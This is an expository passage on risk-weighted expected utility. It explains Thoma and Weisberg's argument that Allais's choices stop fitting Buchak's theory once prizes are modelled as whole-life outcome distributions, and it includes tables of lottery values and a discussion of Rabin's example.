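Betweenness restores only part of the substitution property. Consider again the person who gives an outcome of 0 three times the weight of other outcomes. Her certainty equivalent for an even chance of 4 or 0 is 1. A coin toss between that gamble and 0 is worth 0.4 to her, but if we replace the gamble with 1, the toss is worth only 0.25. Anyone who uses weighted-linear utility to justify Allais's choices still has to explain what she will do at the second stage of a plan.

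### When the safe million is a gamble

REU values depend on how people group outcomes, so Buchak applies the theory only to final outcomes, which include everything a person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg test whether the theory, applied this way, still accounts for the Allais choices that motivated it. Someone who takes the sure million may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have an unexpectedly happy life.

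To model this, Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. They keep Buchak's utilities, so the curves for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are centred on 0, 1 and 2. Each has a standard deviation of 0.2. With w(p) = p², the values are:

| Lottery | Prizes treated as final | Whole-life outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.990 | 0.900 |
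| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.012 | −0.079 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.020 | −0.073 |

The person now prefers B to A and still prefers D to C. Expected utility with the same utilities gives the same two choices, so REU no longer explains the pattern it was meant to explain.

With squared weights, a lottery's value is its mean minus half the average gap between two draws. In A, the two draws now differ only because of luck in the rest of life, and half the average gap is 0.113. In B, the two draws land on the same prize about 80% of the time. This luck widens B's average gap noticeably only in those cases, because good and bad luck almost cancel out when the prizes differ. The uncertainty therefore lowers the value of A by 0.113 and of B by only 0.091. This difference is larger than A's original lead of 0.0099, so the preference reverses.

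A standard deviation of 0.2 is a favorable assumption for REU. It makes $1 million worth five standard deviations, so the person is more than 99.99997% sure that her life without the money will turn out worse than she would expect it to be with the money. A larger standard deviation only makes B look better compared with A.

Thoma and Weisberg also tried other powers of p, from 1 to 10, and looked for combinations that produce both of Allais's choices:

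| Standard deviation | Powers of p that give A and D |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | from 2.05 to almost 2.9 |
| 0.15 | a range between 2.2 and 2.7 |
| 0.19 | a range between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 0.20 | none found |

At 0.20, a person pessimistic enough to choose A over B is already pessimistic enough to choose C over D. At 0.10, the theory works for a range of people, but they have to be very cautious and almost certain that nothing in life could make them worse off by as much as a million dollars would make them better off. Someone who squares probabilities refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, and someone who cubes them refuses even if the prize is $699. Thoma and Weisberg argue that an explanation of Allais's choices shouldn't depend on such special numbers, since many ordinary people make those choices.

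Changing the utility of $5 million doesn't give someone who squares probabilities both preferences either. With a standard deviation of 0.2, she prefers A to B only if that utility is below about 1.26, and D to C only if it is above about 1.39.

Buchak could reply that money also makes life more secure, so the standard deviation should fall as the prize rises. Thoma and Weisberg try standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, but B still beats A with squared weights, by about 0.900 to 0.887. A wider search found some combinations that work, but only for powers between 2.1 and 2.7 and with very little uncertainty after winning. Even these might work for the wrong reason, since people seem to choose A because they are sure to get the money, not because it will protect them later.

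Another possible reply is that people don't think about their whole lives when they choose, and see the million as a guaranteed gain. That may be true, but the theory then needs to explain why they can consider only the money in this choice but include illness or interest rates in another. The need to simplify isn't a sufficient explanation. Thoma and Weisberg report Buchak's own view that, under plausible assumptions, REU and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices about whole lives. If so, applying expected utility to the simple problem approximates those choices better than applying REU does.

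Allais's choices avoid this problem if we treat them as thought experiments, as Buchak does, and stipulate that nothing but the prize matters. The theory then permits choosing A and D. But people who find A attractive are probably imagining a normal life with a million dollars in it, so their reaction is weaker evidence about the stipulated case. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, reject both of Buchak's 2017 replies. In their original article, they allow that a different weighting function or a more realistic model of life might still rescue the theory. The theory doesn't require squaring probabilities, and their search covered only powers of p.

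The same uncertainty weakens Buchak's advantage over expected utility in Rabin's example. On its own, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is worth −$47.50 to the person with linear utility and squared weights. But suppose her future wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the bet is independent of it. Adding the bet raises the value of her position by about $4.70, so she should accept. She should still refuse an even chance of losing $100,000 or winning $110,000, because that bet is large compared with the uncertainty she already faces.
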